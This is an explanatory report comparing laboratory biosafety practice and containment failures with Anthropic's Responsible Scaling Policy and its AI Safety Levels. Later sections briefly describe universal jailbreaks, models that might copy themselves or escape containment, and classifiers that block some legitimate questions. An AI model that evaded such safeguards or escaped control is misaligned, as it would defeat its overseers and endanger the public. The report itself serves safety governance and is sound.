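# Handling powerful AI systems as hazardous material: laboratory biosafety and biosecurity practice applied to frontier AI

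## How laboratories handle dangerous biological and chemical material

Laboratory safety uses rules, equipment and building design to keep dangerous microbes and chemicals from harming laboratory workers and people outside. Biological safety rules sort work into four levels of protection, limit who may enter, and require laboratories to have a committee review experiments in advance and to report accidents. Since at least 2019, researchers have asked whether developers of powerful artificial intelligence should adopt similar practices, since their products may also be able to do great harm. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, loosely based its "AI Safety Levels" on the biological ones. Most people who draw the comparison are thinking of the four levels, which laboratories assign at the end of a longer procedure.

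### Accident and theft

Biosafety measures protect people and the environment from accidental exposure to dangerous biological agents, or from their accidental release. Biosecurity measures protect the agents from theft, loss and deliberate misuse. The University of North Carolina's *Biological Safety Manual* extends biosecurity to equipment and valuable information. It is a biosafety failure if a technician pricks a finger with a contaminated needle, and a biosecurity failure if the technician steals a vial to sell, even if nobody falls ill.

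Biosafety and biosecurity overlap a good deal in daily work. Laboratories keep inventories of dangerous stocks mainly to deter theft, but staff also use them to check what is in the freezer and keep untrained people away from it. Near-miss reports, which are mainly meant to prevent accidents, can also reveal unauthorised work. *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, describes accidents as frequent but usually limited in their consequences, and misuse as rarer but often more severe. The paper is about AI as a tool in biology, rather than AI itself as the hazard. US law has additional rules for "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that only registered facilities and cleared people may hold.

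### From the agent to the containment level

Containment means the barriers and working rules that keep a hazard inside the place where people handle it. The standard American guide to it is *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, published by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The BMBL is advisory. Its editors write in the foreword that no single document could list every combination of risk and remedy, and they name "protocol-driven risk assessment" as its core principle, meaning that a laboratory bases its precautions on an assessment of the particular experiment.

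Laboratories start by assessing the agent. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), a draft policy released on 19 August 2026 and open for comment until 19 October, describes the current thinking. Biologists sort agents that cause human disease into four risk groups. They consider how severe the illness is, how often it kills, how the agent enters the body, how small a dose infects, how readily it spreads and how long it survives in the environment. They also consider how many people in the population at risk are already immune, whether a vaccine or treatment exists, and how much an outbreak would burden hospitals. An unlisted agent is not assumed to be harmless.

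Investigators next assess the planned work, because the same bacterium poses a different risk in a sealed tube than in a centrifuge, where a broken tube can release a fine mist into the air. Under the NIH draft, they must consider what procedures they will use on the agent (such as those involving needles, animals, large culture volumes or anything that makes an aerosol) and whether they will modify it genetically. For a modified organism, they start from the risk of the parent and ask how the change might raise or lower it. If an organism combines genetic sequences from several sources, NIH asks for three analyses, covering the risk groups of the sources, the functions that the sequences may encode, and the chance that the combination does something none of the parts did alone. Investigators begin by assuming that every sequence will work as it did in its original host.

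The laboratory chooses a biosafety level (BSL), one of four graded sets of practices, equipment and building features, only after that. Risk groups and BSLs both run from one to four, and people often confuse them, but the same pathogen can have a different number on each scale. NIH's existing guidelines place HIV in Risk Group 3, for example, while UNC recommends BSL-2 for work with blood-borne pathogens such as HIV in clinical laboratories. The virus can kill, but it travels in blood rather than through the air, so careful handling of needles and protection from splashes remove most of the danger from an ordinary blood sample. A laboratory that grows the virus in large, concentrated quantities needs more containment.

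ABSA, the professional association for biosafety, notes in its *Summary of Changes to the Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* that the sixth edition divides risk assessment into six steps. The laboratory identifies the hazards of the agent, then the hazards of the procedure, and chooses a biosafety level and any extra precautions. A biosafety professional or committee reviews the plan before the laboratory puts it into effect. The laboratory then checks that the staff are proficient and the equipment is sound, and periodically revisits the whole assessment. Stony Brook University tells its researchers to do the assessment before work begins and again whenever a procedure changes.

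### The four biosafety levels

BSL-1 is for microbes that do not consistently cause disease in healthy adults. The University of Richmond's *BSL designations* gives the example of *E. coli*, whose common laboratory strains are harmless. Staff work on an open bench with little protective clothing, behind a door that separates the laboratory from the rest of the building. Most of the rules are good habits. Augusta University requires people to wash their hands before leaving, forbids food, drink and cosmetics in the laboratory, and prohibits mouth pipetting, the old practice of sucking liquid up a glass tube.

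Agents handled at BSL-2 cause human disease, mainly through cuts, swallowing or splashes to the eyes and mouth. Richmond's example is *Staphylococcus aureus*, a bacterium that causes many skin and wound infections. The laboratory restricts entry, has self-closing doors, posts warning signs and sets rules for handling needles and broken glass. Workers wear coats and gloves, with face protection as needed, and use a biological safety cabinet for any step that could cause splashes or aerosols. They also have access to an autoclave, which uses steam to kill any agents left in the waste.

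BSL-3 is for agents that can cause serious or fatal disease when inhaled, with tuberculosis as the usual example. Florida State University's *BSL-3 Criteria* call for specific training, supervision by scientists experienced with these agents, and the use of cabinets, other containment devices or suitable protective gear for every manipulation of infectious material. BSL-3 also relies much more on the building than lower levels do, with two sets of doors between the laboratory and the corridor, and ventilation that draws air into the laboratory when a door opens.

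Marburg virus, which causes an often fatal haemorrhagic fever, is handled at BSL-4. Florida State University's *BSL 4* describes two ways to isolate the worker completely. One is a Class III cabinet, a gas-tight box with gloves built into its wall. The other is a full-body suit with its own air supply, kept at higher pressure than the room so that a small tear leaks air outward. A BSL-4 laboratory normally occupies a separate building or a completely isolated zone with its own specialised ventilation.

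These requirements fall into two layers. Primary barriers, such as safety cabinets, sealed centrifuge cups and BSL-4 suits, are used at the hazard itself and mainly protect the person at the bench. An ordinary safety cabinet draws air in at the front, away from the worker's face, and filters its exhaust. Secondary barriers are part of the building and protect people outside when something has gone wrong at the bench. They include airlocks, controlled zones, inward air flow and wastewater treatment. Protective clothing usually supplements a cabinet, but UNC notes that it can become the primary barrier where no cabinet will fit, as in fieldwork or facility repairs.

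### Who has to agree, and who has to hear about it

The NIH draft requires researchers to get approval before starting work, and more dangerous or uncertain work needs approval from a higher level. One member or a small group from the institution's biosafety committee can approve work with an unmodified Risk Group 2 agent, but the full committee must approve work with Risk Groups 3 and 4. NIH must also approve research on new, emerging or animal-borne agents that have no risk group or recommended containment level, and first requests to handle the more dangerous groups at lower containment than usual. The committee must have at least five members, two of them with no other tie to the institution, and members may not vote on projects in which they take part or have a financial interest. Approvals last at most three years.

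Reporting rules are also stricter at higher biosafety levels. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* summarises the rules now in force. Laboratories have 30 days to report significant problems, but they must immediately report an overt exposure at BSL-2 and even a potential exposure at BSL-3 and BSL-4. The draft would require first notice of serious incidents within 24 hours and a full report within 30 days. At the two highest levels, it would also require reports of equipment failures that might have led to a release, even when the backup system worked. The reasoning is that the loss of one of two barriers reveals something about a laboratory's risk that would also be useful to other laboratories with the same equipment. For less serious incidents, the draft proposes a national centre to collect voluntary, confidential near-miss reports. NIH could not use these reports against the institution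 unless someone was infected or the agent reached the environment.

NIH influences laboratories through funding, because it can attach conditions to a grant or end it. The draft would cover all biomedical research on biohazards at any institution that takes NIH funds, whoever pays for the project. NIH can only encourage private companies without NIH funding to follow it. This limit matters for applying the system to AI companies, which are also private.

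### The chemical counterpart

Chemical hazards, unlike pathogens, do not multiply. Chemists manage them using the hierarchy of controls, which ranks safety measures from best to worst. The best measure is to eliminate the hazard, for instance by redesigning a synthesis so that it no longer needs a toxic solvent. If that is impossible, the chemist uses a less harmful substance, such as toluene instead of benzene, which causes leukaemia. Engineering controls come third and put a physical device between the worker and the substance, such as a fume hood, a ventilated enclosure that carries vapour away. Administrative controls come fourth and govern how people work, through training, written procedures, and limits on who may be in the room and for how long. Gloves, goggles and respirators come last.

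The order reflects how much each remedy depends on people's behaviour. Staff cannot spill a solvent that the laboratory does not keep. A fume hood protects everyone who works at it, provided that somebody maintains it. A rule works only when people follow it, and a glove protects one person until it tears. UNC nevertheless calls strict adherence to standard practice the most important element of containment, which seems to reverse the ranking. This is probably because a microbiologist who studies tuberculosis cannot eliminate it from the experiment, and a safety cabinet protects very little if the person using it moves carelessly. Biologists do substitute where they can, using weakened strains or strains that cannot replicate, and the NIH draft recognises such "biological containment" alongside the physical kind.

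In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal workplace regulator, makes much of this law. Its laboratory standard requires employers to write a chemical hygiene plan where staff use hazardous chemicals on a laboratory scale. The plan must include operating procedures, criteria for choosing control measures, a way to ensure that fume hoods work, and arrangements for training and medical attention. It must also name a responsible chemical hygiene officer, state which operations need the employer's prior approval, and provide extra protection, such as a designated work area, for work with carcinogens, substances that harm reproduction and acute poisons. The employer has to review the plan at least once a year. The standard leaves employers to choose the controls for each chemical but makes them plan in writing beforehand, so that an inspector can check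 the laboratory against the plan.

### The same questions for software

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability reached so far. Developers train it by having a computer adjust an enormous set of numbers until the program gives useful answers. A frontier model may become ordinary within a year.

Those learned numbers are the model's weights, which are stored in a file. Anyone with the file and powerful enough computers can run the model. The weights are the nearest thing in AI to the vial in the freezer, except that a thief can copy them and leave the original in place. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight models.

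Safeguards are the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests and the filters that block them. A filter stands between the user and the model, somewhat as a safety cabinet stands between the worker and the culture. Safety training changes the model's own behaviour, so it is more like weakening a strain.

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. Evaluators often run it with the safeguards off to find the upper limit of the model's abilities. This combines characterising a hazard with handling it at full strength, two steps that biologists try to keep separate.

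AI companies limit the danger of risky tests by running them in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to restrict what a program inside it can reach, such as files, other machines or the internet. The sandbox corresponds to a laboratory's primary barrier, and the company's wider network controls would correspond to the secondary barrier.

### The argument for borrowing

The general case for treating frontier models in this way has three premises and a conclusion.

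1. Harm can arise before release, while a developer is still training, testing or storing a model.
2. A single failure can be very costly.
3. The people who do the work will make mistakes.

*Conclusion:* precautions should be in place before the work starts, and they should grow with the hazard.

The first premise separates this approach from ordinary product safety. If all the harm came from customers, a thorough check on the day of release would be enough. The second premise rules out trial and error, which is how most software improves after a company releases it, as users find faults and the company fixes them.

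The third premise rests on arithmetic as much as on human nature. In an invented example, a procedure goes wrong one time in a thousand and a laboratory performs it a thousand times a year. The chance of at least one error in a year is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%, and over five years it exceeds 99%. If a second barrier fails one time in a hundred, independently of the first error, the chance that both fail together at least once in a year is about 1%. Better training might halve the error rate, but the second barrier reduces the yearly risk far more. This result depends heavily on the failures being independent. A power cut that stops both the cabinet fan and the building's exhaust defeats two barriers at once, so the second adds very little protection.

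The argument also depends on two assumptions that its supporters tend to leave unstated. The first is that precautions are burdensome, since otherwise everyone would use the strictest level for everything. This is why NIH says it wants to remove "red tape for low-risk research." The second is that someone can estimate the hazard, at least roughly, before the work begins. Biologists usually can, because they know the parent organism or a relative of it. When they can't, under the NIH draft, the local committee must send the decision upward rather than guess. The cases address whether AI developers can make such estimates.

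The idea that machine learning could copy laboratory practice goes back at least to *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research* (2019), by Aviv Ovadya and Jess Whittlestone. The paper covers synthetic media, meaning machine-made or altered images, audio, video and text, and what researchers should publish. Ovadya and Whittlestone worried about an "access ratchet", in which a harmful technique that has become easy to use can't be made hard to use again. They thought machine learning might imitate information security, the ethics boards that review research on people, and biosafety. They listed seven components of biosafety: set procedures, a safety officer inside the laboratory, training, safety built into rooms and tools, outside audits, graded safety levels, and an organisation such as the CDC to define those levels.

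Ovadya and Whittlestone were concerned about misuse by outsiders, so they were drawing on biosafety for what laboratories would largely call a biosecurity problem. Their summary also ties safety procedures directly to the microbe's risk group, with Ebola at level 4, and skips the assessment of the planned work that UNC and NIH put in between. Their list of seven practices leaves out incident reports too. These are small gaps in a short survey, but an AI company that copied only the list would have numbered levels without much of the procedure that makes them useful in a laboratory. Ovadya and Whittlestone warned that the existence of a practice in another field does not prove that people there follow it consistently or that it does more good than harm, and they left both points to be checked.

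## When laboratory containment failed

The published record of laboratory-acquired infections and escapes is one place to check whether people follow the rules and whether the rules work. A laboratory-acquired infection is one that somebody catches, or can reasonably be assumed to have caught, through laboratory work. An escape happens when a pathogen accidentally gets out of containment after a procedure or equipment fails.

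### Infections and escapes since 2000

*Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) is a scoping review, which maps published work without trying to measure an effect. Chatham House (2023), a policy institute that took part in the work, calls it the most comprehensive survey of these accidents to date. Blacksell and colleagues searched PubMed, an index of medical papers, and three collections of incident reports, and read articles in English, Chinese and German. Two of them searched separately and compared results, and a third checked the data. They excluded reports that lacked detail or described an exposure without an infection, which left 94 reports covering 309 infections and eight deaths. They also found 16 pathogen escapes.

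Risk Group 2 agents, which are fairly ordinary microbes, caused 81% of the infections. One of them, *Salmonella* Typhimurium, a common cause of food poisoning, caused half. A single outbreak of it infected 109 people across 38 US states, including students in teaching laboratories and staff in clinical ones. But 12 of the 16 escapes involved Risk Group 3 agents, and four of the 16 came from vaccine plants. Blacksell and colleagues attributed 69% of the infections to procedural error and about 7% each to needlestick injuries and spills. Their table of escapes lists procedural error as the cause of ten and engineering failure as the cause of one, with no cause stated for the other five.

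These totals are uncertain. Nine online reports supplied 166 of the 309 infections, more than all 85 journal articles together. Laboratories mostly report voluntarily, and a worker who develops tuberculosis where the disease is common may never learn that it came from the laboratory. Blacksell and colleagues warn that their data may be only "the tip of the iceberg." The same group's update, *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025), counted 712 infections between 2000 and 2024. Three more years can hardly account for more than twice as many cases, so the total must depend a good deal on how reviewers search and what they include. Dhawan and colleagues also describe most causes as unknown or under-reported, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on the 69%.

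### Pirbright, 2007

Two organisations shared a site at Pirbright in Surrey. The Institute for Animal Health, a publicly funded laboratory, studied small amounts of foot-and-mouth virus, which infects cattle, sheep and pigs. Merial, a private company, grew the virus in 6,000-litre batches to make vaccine. Both worked at the strictest British containment category for animal pathogens. Each disinfected its liquid waste and sent it through pipes to a shared plant for a final treatment with caustic soda. Merial's disinfection probably left some virus alive, so the pipes had to contain it, but they were old and defective.

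The government asked the biologist Brian Spratt to investigate. In his *Independent Review of the safety of UK facilities handling foot-and-mouth disease virus*, Spratt (2007) thought the most likely explanation was that virus leaked from the drains into the soil and contractors' vehicles carried it to a farm. Inspectors found no fault in the laboratories' air handling. Spratt could not prove his explanation, because nobody had shown experimentally that live virus reached the ground. The genetic evidence also could not show which laboratory's stock the virus came from, since it differed from Merial's at five positions in its sequence and from the institute's at six.

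*Foot and Mouth Disease 2007* (Anderson, 2008), an official review of the government's response, dates the first farm's infection to about 26 July. The farmer was the first person to notice, seeing that an animal was "off colour" on 29 July, and called the authorities on 2 August. Scientists at Pirbright confirmed the disease a day later and soon identified a strain held nowhere else in the UK. The government declared the outbreak over on 8 September, but four days later vets confirmed another case, and the disease eventually reached eight farms.

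People had known for years that the pipes needed replacing. The institute, Merial and the agriculture ministry, Defra, had discussed it at length but had not found the money. Defra's inspector knew that live virus probably entered the drains but trusted the final treatment plant to kill it. Anderson found that the ministry had accepted this as a "tacit risk" and never formally escalated it. The institute's biosafety officer apparently did not know about the live virus. Defra licensed and inspected the institute and was also its largest funder. Its routine inspections did not test any of the equipment.

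Defra then made Merial's licence conditional on better drains, and the government decided to move inspection to the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator. Merial regained its licence on 6 November 2007. On 19 November a faulty valve released live virus into the drains again, but the improved system contained it. The institute had not heard that Merial had resumed making vaccine, because the two had never agreed the information-sharing protocol that the licence required.

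### The CDC laboratories, 2014

CDC helps write the American biosafety manual, but its staff made two serious mistakes within six months. On 5 June 2014 a scientist in its bioterrorism response laboratory treated anthrax bacteria with chemicals to kill them, so that colleagues could use the remains at BSL-2 to test a faster way of identifying bacteria. The treatment came from a CDC team that had used it on *Brucella*, which does not form spores. Anthrax bacteria do form spores, which can survive treatments that kill ordinary cells. The scientist put some of the material on plates of growth medium, saw nothing grow in 24 hours, and moved the rest out of BSL-3. The safeguard that failed was inactivation, the step that kills organisms so that material can safely leave containment.

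Staff discovered the mistake by luck. The scientist had meant to sterilise the plates and throw them away, but had trouble opening the steriliser's door and put them back in the incubator. On 13 June a colleague found anthrax growing on one. CDC (2014), the agency's internal report, concedes that it would not have discovered the incident if the plates had gone into the steriliser on time. Frieden, then CDC's director, told Congress in *Review of CDC Anthrax Lab Incident* that the agency had recommended antibiotics for 81 staff. Nobody fell ill, and later tests suggested that the treatment applied to the samples before they left the laboratory had killed nearly everything in them.

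CDC named the lack of a written study plan approved by senior staff as the main cause. A harmless strain would have been enough for the experiment. The test for survivors had a less obvious weakness, because the chemicals could have carried over onto the plates and slowed any growth. The previous section's calculation for two barriers assumed that they fail independently, but here the same chemicals that failed to kill every spore may also have hidden the survivors.

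The same laboratory had sent out live anthrax by mistake in 2006. In response, it required the principal investigator to sign for DNA samples before they left, but the 2014 samples were proteins, and staff did not follow the rule. Frieden acknowledged that CDC had dealt with individual incidents over the years without effectively addressing the broader pattern.

In the other mistake, a scientist in CDC's influenza laboratory contaminated a mild bird flu virus with H5N1, a far more dangerous one. CDC's *Report on the Inadvertent Cross-Contamination and Shipment of a Laboratory Specimen* (2014) gives 17 January as the most likely date. According to CDC's *Timeline for Influenza H5N1 Incident*, the laboratory shipped the culture to a government poultry laboratory on 12 March. Researchers there saw chickens fall unexpectedly ill, tested the virus and alerted the influenza laboratory on 23 May,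 18 weeks after the contamination. The CDC official responsible for select agents did not hear of it until 9 July. Akst reports in *Haste Caused CDC Bird Flu Contamination?* that the scientist was overworked and hurrying to a meeting.

In a statement that August, CDC (2014) said that the incident did not appear to have posed a safety risk, because both laboratories had handled the virus at an enhanced BSL-3. Two viruses had been mixed, but they stayed contained. Blacksell and colleagues still include the incident among their 12 "external" escapes, those that reached the outside environment. If CDC's account is right, it should not be counted, and the total is 11.

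After the two incidents, CDC stopped all biological material from leaving its BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories until it had reviewed each laboratory. It appointed a single director of laboratory safety and set up an outside advisory group. It also planned to have both the sending and the receiving laboratory confirm that inactivated material was dead. Its influenza laboratories began introducing standard tests for cross-contamination before transfers.

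### Lanzhou, 2019

The largest escape in the review happened in mid-2019, when a plant in Lanzhou, China, that made *Brucella* vaccine released the bacterium. *Brucella* causes brucellosis, mainly a disease of livestock. Blacksell and colleagues link 10,528 human infections to the plant, 34 times as many as all the laboratory-acquired infections they counted worldwide over two decades. They attribute the release to expired disinfectant, so the failed barrier was again a chemical step that should have killed the agent. Their account is one of the least detailed in the review. It does not explain who noticed the release, how long that took or what the plant changed afterwards, so the case is much less useful than Pirbright for preventing another escape.

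### Causes that recur

Blacksell and colleagues use "procedural error" for any known or suspected breach of safety procedure, including poor training and the wrong choice of equipment, so the term covers more than carelessness at the bench. They apply it to the old smallpox vials that staff found in cold storage on the NIH campus in 2014, which was a failure to keep an inventory. Expired disinfectant is at least partly a failure of stock control. In *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021*, El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues (2022) examined nine incidents that led to infection and found that most of the people affected were highly educated and had years of experience.

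Pirbright shows how maintenance can be neglected when several organisations are involved. Merial knew what went into the pipes, the institute managed the plant at the other end, and Defra knew something of both. Each could reasonably think that another was handling the maintenance. Something similar could happen if an AI company hired another firm to run dangerous tests and neither checked all of the containment.

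Several failures, including those involving the anthrax and influenza samples, began with material that people wrongly believed to be harmless. In 2009, CDC learned that a *Brucella* strain it had shipped to other laboratories since as early as 2001 was more dangerous than the vaccine strain it was thought to be. CDC discovered the error only because better tests had become available. US military laboratories also shipped live anthrax after failing to inactivate it completely. Such mistakes undermine graded containment because staff choose precautions to suit what they think they are handling. An AI developer would make a similar mistake if it underestimated what a model can do, or trusted safeguards that do not work, and so tested the model under light containment.

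### Why a count gives no failure rate

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the amount of work that could have produced them, such as hours at the bench or years of laboratory operation. Blacksell and colleagues have only the number of failures. The United States accounts for 238 of the 309 infections they counted, which could mean that American laboratories are more dangerous, more numerous, or more likely to report infections. Likewise, Risk Group 4 agents caused only three infections, but very few people work with them.

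*Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* cites 38 BSL-4 laboratories worldwide in 2010 and 2011 but no official total for BSL-3 laboratories, only an estimate of several thousand. It has better figures for US work with select agents. Laboratories reported 11 infections from 2004 to 2010, and 10,639 people had approved access in 2010. If the workforce stayed that size for all seven years, the rate was 11 ÷ (10,639 × 7), or about 1.5 infections per 10,000 workers per year.

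Even this rate is a rough guess, because some approved workers may rarely touch an agent while others handle one every day. If laboratories reported only one infection in ten, the true rate would be about 15 per 10,000. The rate also covers only select agents, so it leaves out most of the *Salmonella* cases that dominate the worldwide count. It is also a poor measure of harm, since one release like Lanzhou can do more harm than hundreds of small accidents.

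AI companies should find it easier than laboratories do to collect the denominator of a failure rate, because their computers can log how many tests they run, for how long and under what restrictions. The rate would still be accurate only if the companies counted their failures honestly.

### How well does containment work?

This record can be read as evidence that the rules work. Sixteen known escapes in more than two decades is few for thousands of high-containment laboratories, and most of them caused no known infections. Even while investigating Pirbright, Spratt described the safety record of Britain's high-containment laboratories as "excellent (albeit not perfect)", and credited it largely to prompt action after earlier accidents. Reported infections also seem to have fallen since the mid-twentieth century. A 1951 survey of about 5,000 US laboratories found 1,342 infections and 39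 deaths, far more than Blacksell and colleagues found worldwide. But the survey figures came from asking laboratories directly, while Blacksell and colleagues relied on published reports, so the difference in method may explain some of the apparent fall.

The unfavourable reading is that even the strictest regime leaks. Pirbright held the top British category for animal pathogens, and *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* lists an escape of the SARS virus from a BSL-4 laboratory in Taiwan in 2003. Routine laboratory checks caught none of the three best-documented failures, which came to light through a farmer, a stuck steriliser door and some sick chickens, so there have probably been others that nobody noticed. Escapes may also become more frequent if more laboratories do risky work, even if each is as safe as before. An unnamed former US health official told Axios, for *A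 convergence of biological risks*, that the number of such laboratories has grown.

Both readings fit the record, because neither the number of escapes nor the volume of work is known. The record is much better evidence of how containment fails than of how often. Single barriers fail for mundane reasons, in well-regarded institutions as well as poor ones, and the damage depends largely on whether the next barrier holds. Pirbright comes close to a natural experiment. Live virus probably entered the drains there in the summer of 2007, when the pipes were defective, and the disease reached eight farms. Live virus certainly entered the drains that November, after the pipes had been repaired, and the disease reached no farms.

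## Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

Matching precautions to a hazard level works only if the level is right, as CDC's anthrax accident showed. Anthropic adopted this approach in September 2023, when it published a Responsible Scaling Policy built on numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It has rewritten the policy twice since then, and the levels now matter much less.

### The first version, 2023

Anthropic (2023) wrote the policy to prevent catastrophes, by which it meant events such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. It sorted models by what they could do:

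- ASL-1: models that obviously pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program or a language model from 2018.
- ASL-2: models with early signs of dangerous abilities that are not yet much use to an attacker, because the information is unreliable or a search engine would supply it too. Anthropic put its own Claude 2 here.
- ASL-3: models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or that show early signs of being able to copy themselves and keep running without human help.
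- ASL-4 and above: not yet defined. Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model.

Anthropic assessed a model's abilities as if it had no safety training, because a thief could almost certainly remove that training for less than 1% of the cost of making the model. Each level required containment measures for the risks of possessing a model, which might be stolen or escape during internal use, and deployment measures for harm from people using it. At ASL-3, Anthropic promised to make it unlikely that anyone without a state's resources could steal the weights. It also promised to release a model only if leading experts could not get it to help with causing a catastrophe after many dozens of hours of trying on each dangerous subject.

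If a model came close to the abilities of the next level, Anthropic had to have that level's containment measures running before it trained the model further, and would pause training until they were ready. If Anthropic found that a model had already passed the next level, it would lock down the weights at once, and senior executives would consider deleting them. Anthropic also committed to planning its finances so that it could afford a pause.

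A model can cross a danger line between two tests, so Anthropic tried to build in a margin. It measured progress in "effective compute", roughly the computing power a model would have needed if training methods had never improved. It planned to test after every fourfold increase and to set its warning tests to trigger at about a sixth of the effective compute at which the real danger would begin. If the danger begins at 600 units, the warning threshold is 100. A model tested at 99 passes, but its next test, at 396, triggers the warning before the model reaches 600. The margin works only if the tests detect what they are meant to detect and somebody knows roughly where the danger line is.

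Anthropic pledged to pause, but its board could amend the policy. The company also reserved the right to loosen it in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Ordinary commercial competition did not justify loosening it.

| | Biosafety levels | AI Safety Levels (version 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| What the level depends on | The agent and the planned work | What the model could do without its safeguards |
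| Who decides | The investigator and a biosafety committee with outside members | Anthropic, which shares the results with its board |
| When | Before work starts, and again if the procedure changes | During training, after each fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months |
| What follows | Practices, equipment and building features | Security for the weights and safeguards against misuse, or a pause |

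Anthropic was developer, inspector and licensing authority at once, so no outside body could refuse it permission to continue. The arrangement at Pirbright, where the inspector was also the laboratory's largest funder, was weak, but it did separate the inspector from the laboratory. A biologist can also handle the same virus at different biosafety levels depending on the procedure, whereas a model's ASL depended almost entirely on the model and not on the work planned for it.

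### Revisions before the first real test

Anthropic found several lapses when it reviewed its first year under the policy. Its public log of changes, Anthropic (2026), records that one round of tests finished three days late, that some tests omitted basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, and that the tests in one subject were not designed to establish the sixfold margin. Anthropic judged that none of these lapses created more than minimal risk. In October 2024, version 2.0 of the policy extended the three-month interval to six months and dropped the requirement for a sixfold margin, because the science of testing could not yet support such a precise figure.

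The same version narrowed the meaning of "ASL-3", which had referred both to a set of safeguards and to a model that needed them. Anthropic now used "ASL" only for the safeguards and called the dangerous abilities "capability thresholds", much as biologists assign biosafety levels to laboratories and risk groups to pathogens. It also decided that early signs of self-copying no longer needed ASL-3 safeguards and should only prompt more tests. This may have been a sensible correction, since Anthropic had set the original threshold before it understood the threat well, but outsiders can't easily tell such a correction from a company moving a limit as its models approach it.

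In March 2025, in version 2.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic withdrew its promise to define each safety level before its models reached the one below. Its stated reason was that dangerous abilities do not emerge in neat groups. Two months later, Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards for the first time.

### Claude Opus 4 and ASL-3

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with ASL-3 safeguards, although it had not determined that the model needed them. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training, such as an undergraduate degree, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic wrote that its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough below this threshold to stay at ASL-2, though it had improved somewhat on tasks related to biological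 weapons.

Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some of these tasks, including ones about acquiring viruses. It also behaved more worryingly when experts probed it, and was better at using tools and carrying out long, multi-step tasks. Some outside testers told Anthropic that the model performed qualitatively differently from any other they had tested. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model from the same generation, improved only modestly and did not come near the threshold.

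All of this is indirect evidence of what biosecurity researchers call uplift, or how much more people succeed with a model than without it. The tasks were stand-ins for parts of making a weapon. A model may do well on them and still give a novice little practical help, because the real work is long, needs skill and often fails. Anthropic recognised this and was still assessing whether Opus 4 needed the stronger safeguards when it released the model.

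"Could not rule out" was enough because version 2.0 had dropped tests with fixed pass marks and instead required Anthropic to show that a model was far enough below a threshold. Anthropic could show this for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but not for Opus 4, so the stricter safeguards applied by default. Biologists similarly do not assume that an unlisted agent is harmless. The drawbacks of applying the stricter safeguards unnecessarily were also fairly small. The safeguards needed a moderate amount of extra computing power and blocked some legitimate questions, and Anthropic could return to ASL-2 if further tests were reassuring.

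Most of the new deployment safeguards targeted "universal jailbreaks", ways of phrasing requests that reliably get past a model's protections. Anthropic's advisers thought an attacker would need help repeatedly over a long period, so a trick that works once is much less dangerous than one that works every time. The main addition was a set of separate AI models, called classifiers, that check users' requests and Claude's answers and block a narrow range of harmful content as it appears. To train them, Anthropic wrote out which uses were forbidden, which were permissible but close to forbidden ones, and which were clearly fine, then had an AI generate examples of each. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons.

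Other safeguards were meant to catch what the classifiers missed. Slower monitoring systems reviewed conversations afterwards, outside researchers could earn rewards for reporting jailbreaks, and hired specialists watched online forums and black markets for jailbreaks. Anthropic aimed to fix newly found weaknesses within days or weeks. Vetted organisations with a legitimate need could get exemptions from some of the blocking. Anthropic also tightened the security of the weights, but in the same month version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders from the attackers this security had to stop. Anthropic argued that so few employees could steal a model that they hardly affected the risk.

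### Version 3.0 and the weaker pledge

When Anthropic released Opus 4, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Anthropic replaced that policy with version 3.0 in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI analysis by Williams and Freund, calls this the most significant update so far. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the stricter safeguards are in the second category, and Anthropic does not promise to meet them alone.

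In a post explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) credited the old policy with some successes. The pressure to meet ASL-3 had led its staff to develop better classifiers, the safeguards had proved affordable, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within months. But Anthropic had also expected that a model crossing a threshold would be a clear event, which it could use to persuade governments and competitors to act. Instead, it found a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. A large trial that it supported, in which people did real laboratory work, also gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

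Governments had also been slow to act, and the higher levels looked impossible for one company to reach alone. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which thinks that nobody can yet secure model weights against the most capable states and that doing so will probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

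The ambiguity alone does not justify a weaker pledge, because Anthropic faced the same ambiguity in May 2025 and responded by switching on stronger safeguards. But when the next safeguards are out of reach, a company that cannot rule out needing them must either stop or go ahead without them. Version 3.0 bases that choice on what competitors do. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and work for the public benefit.

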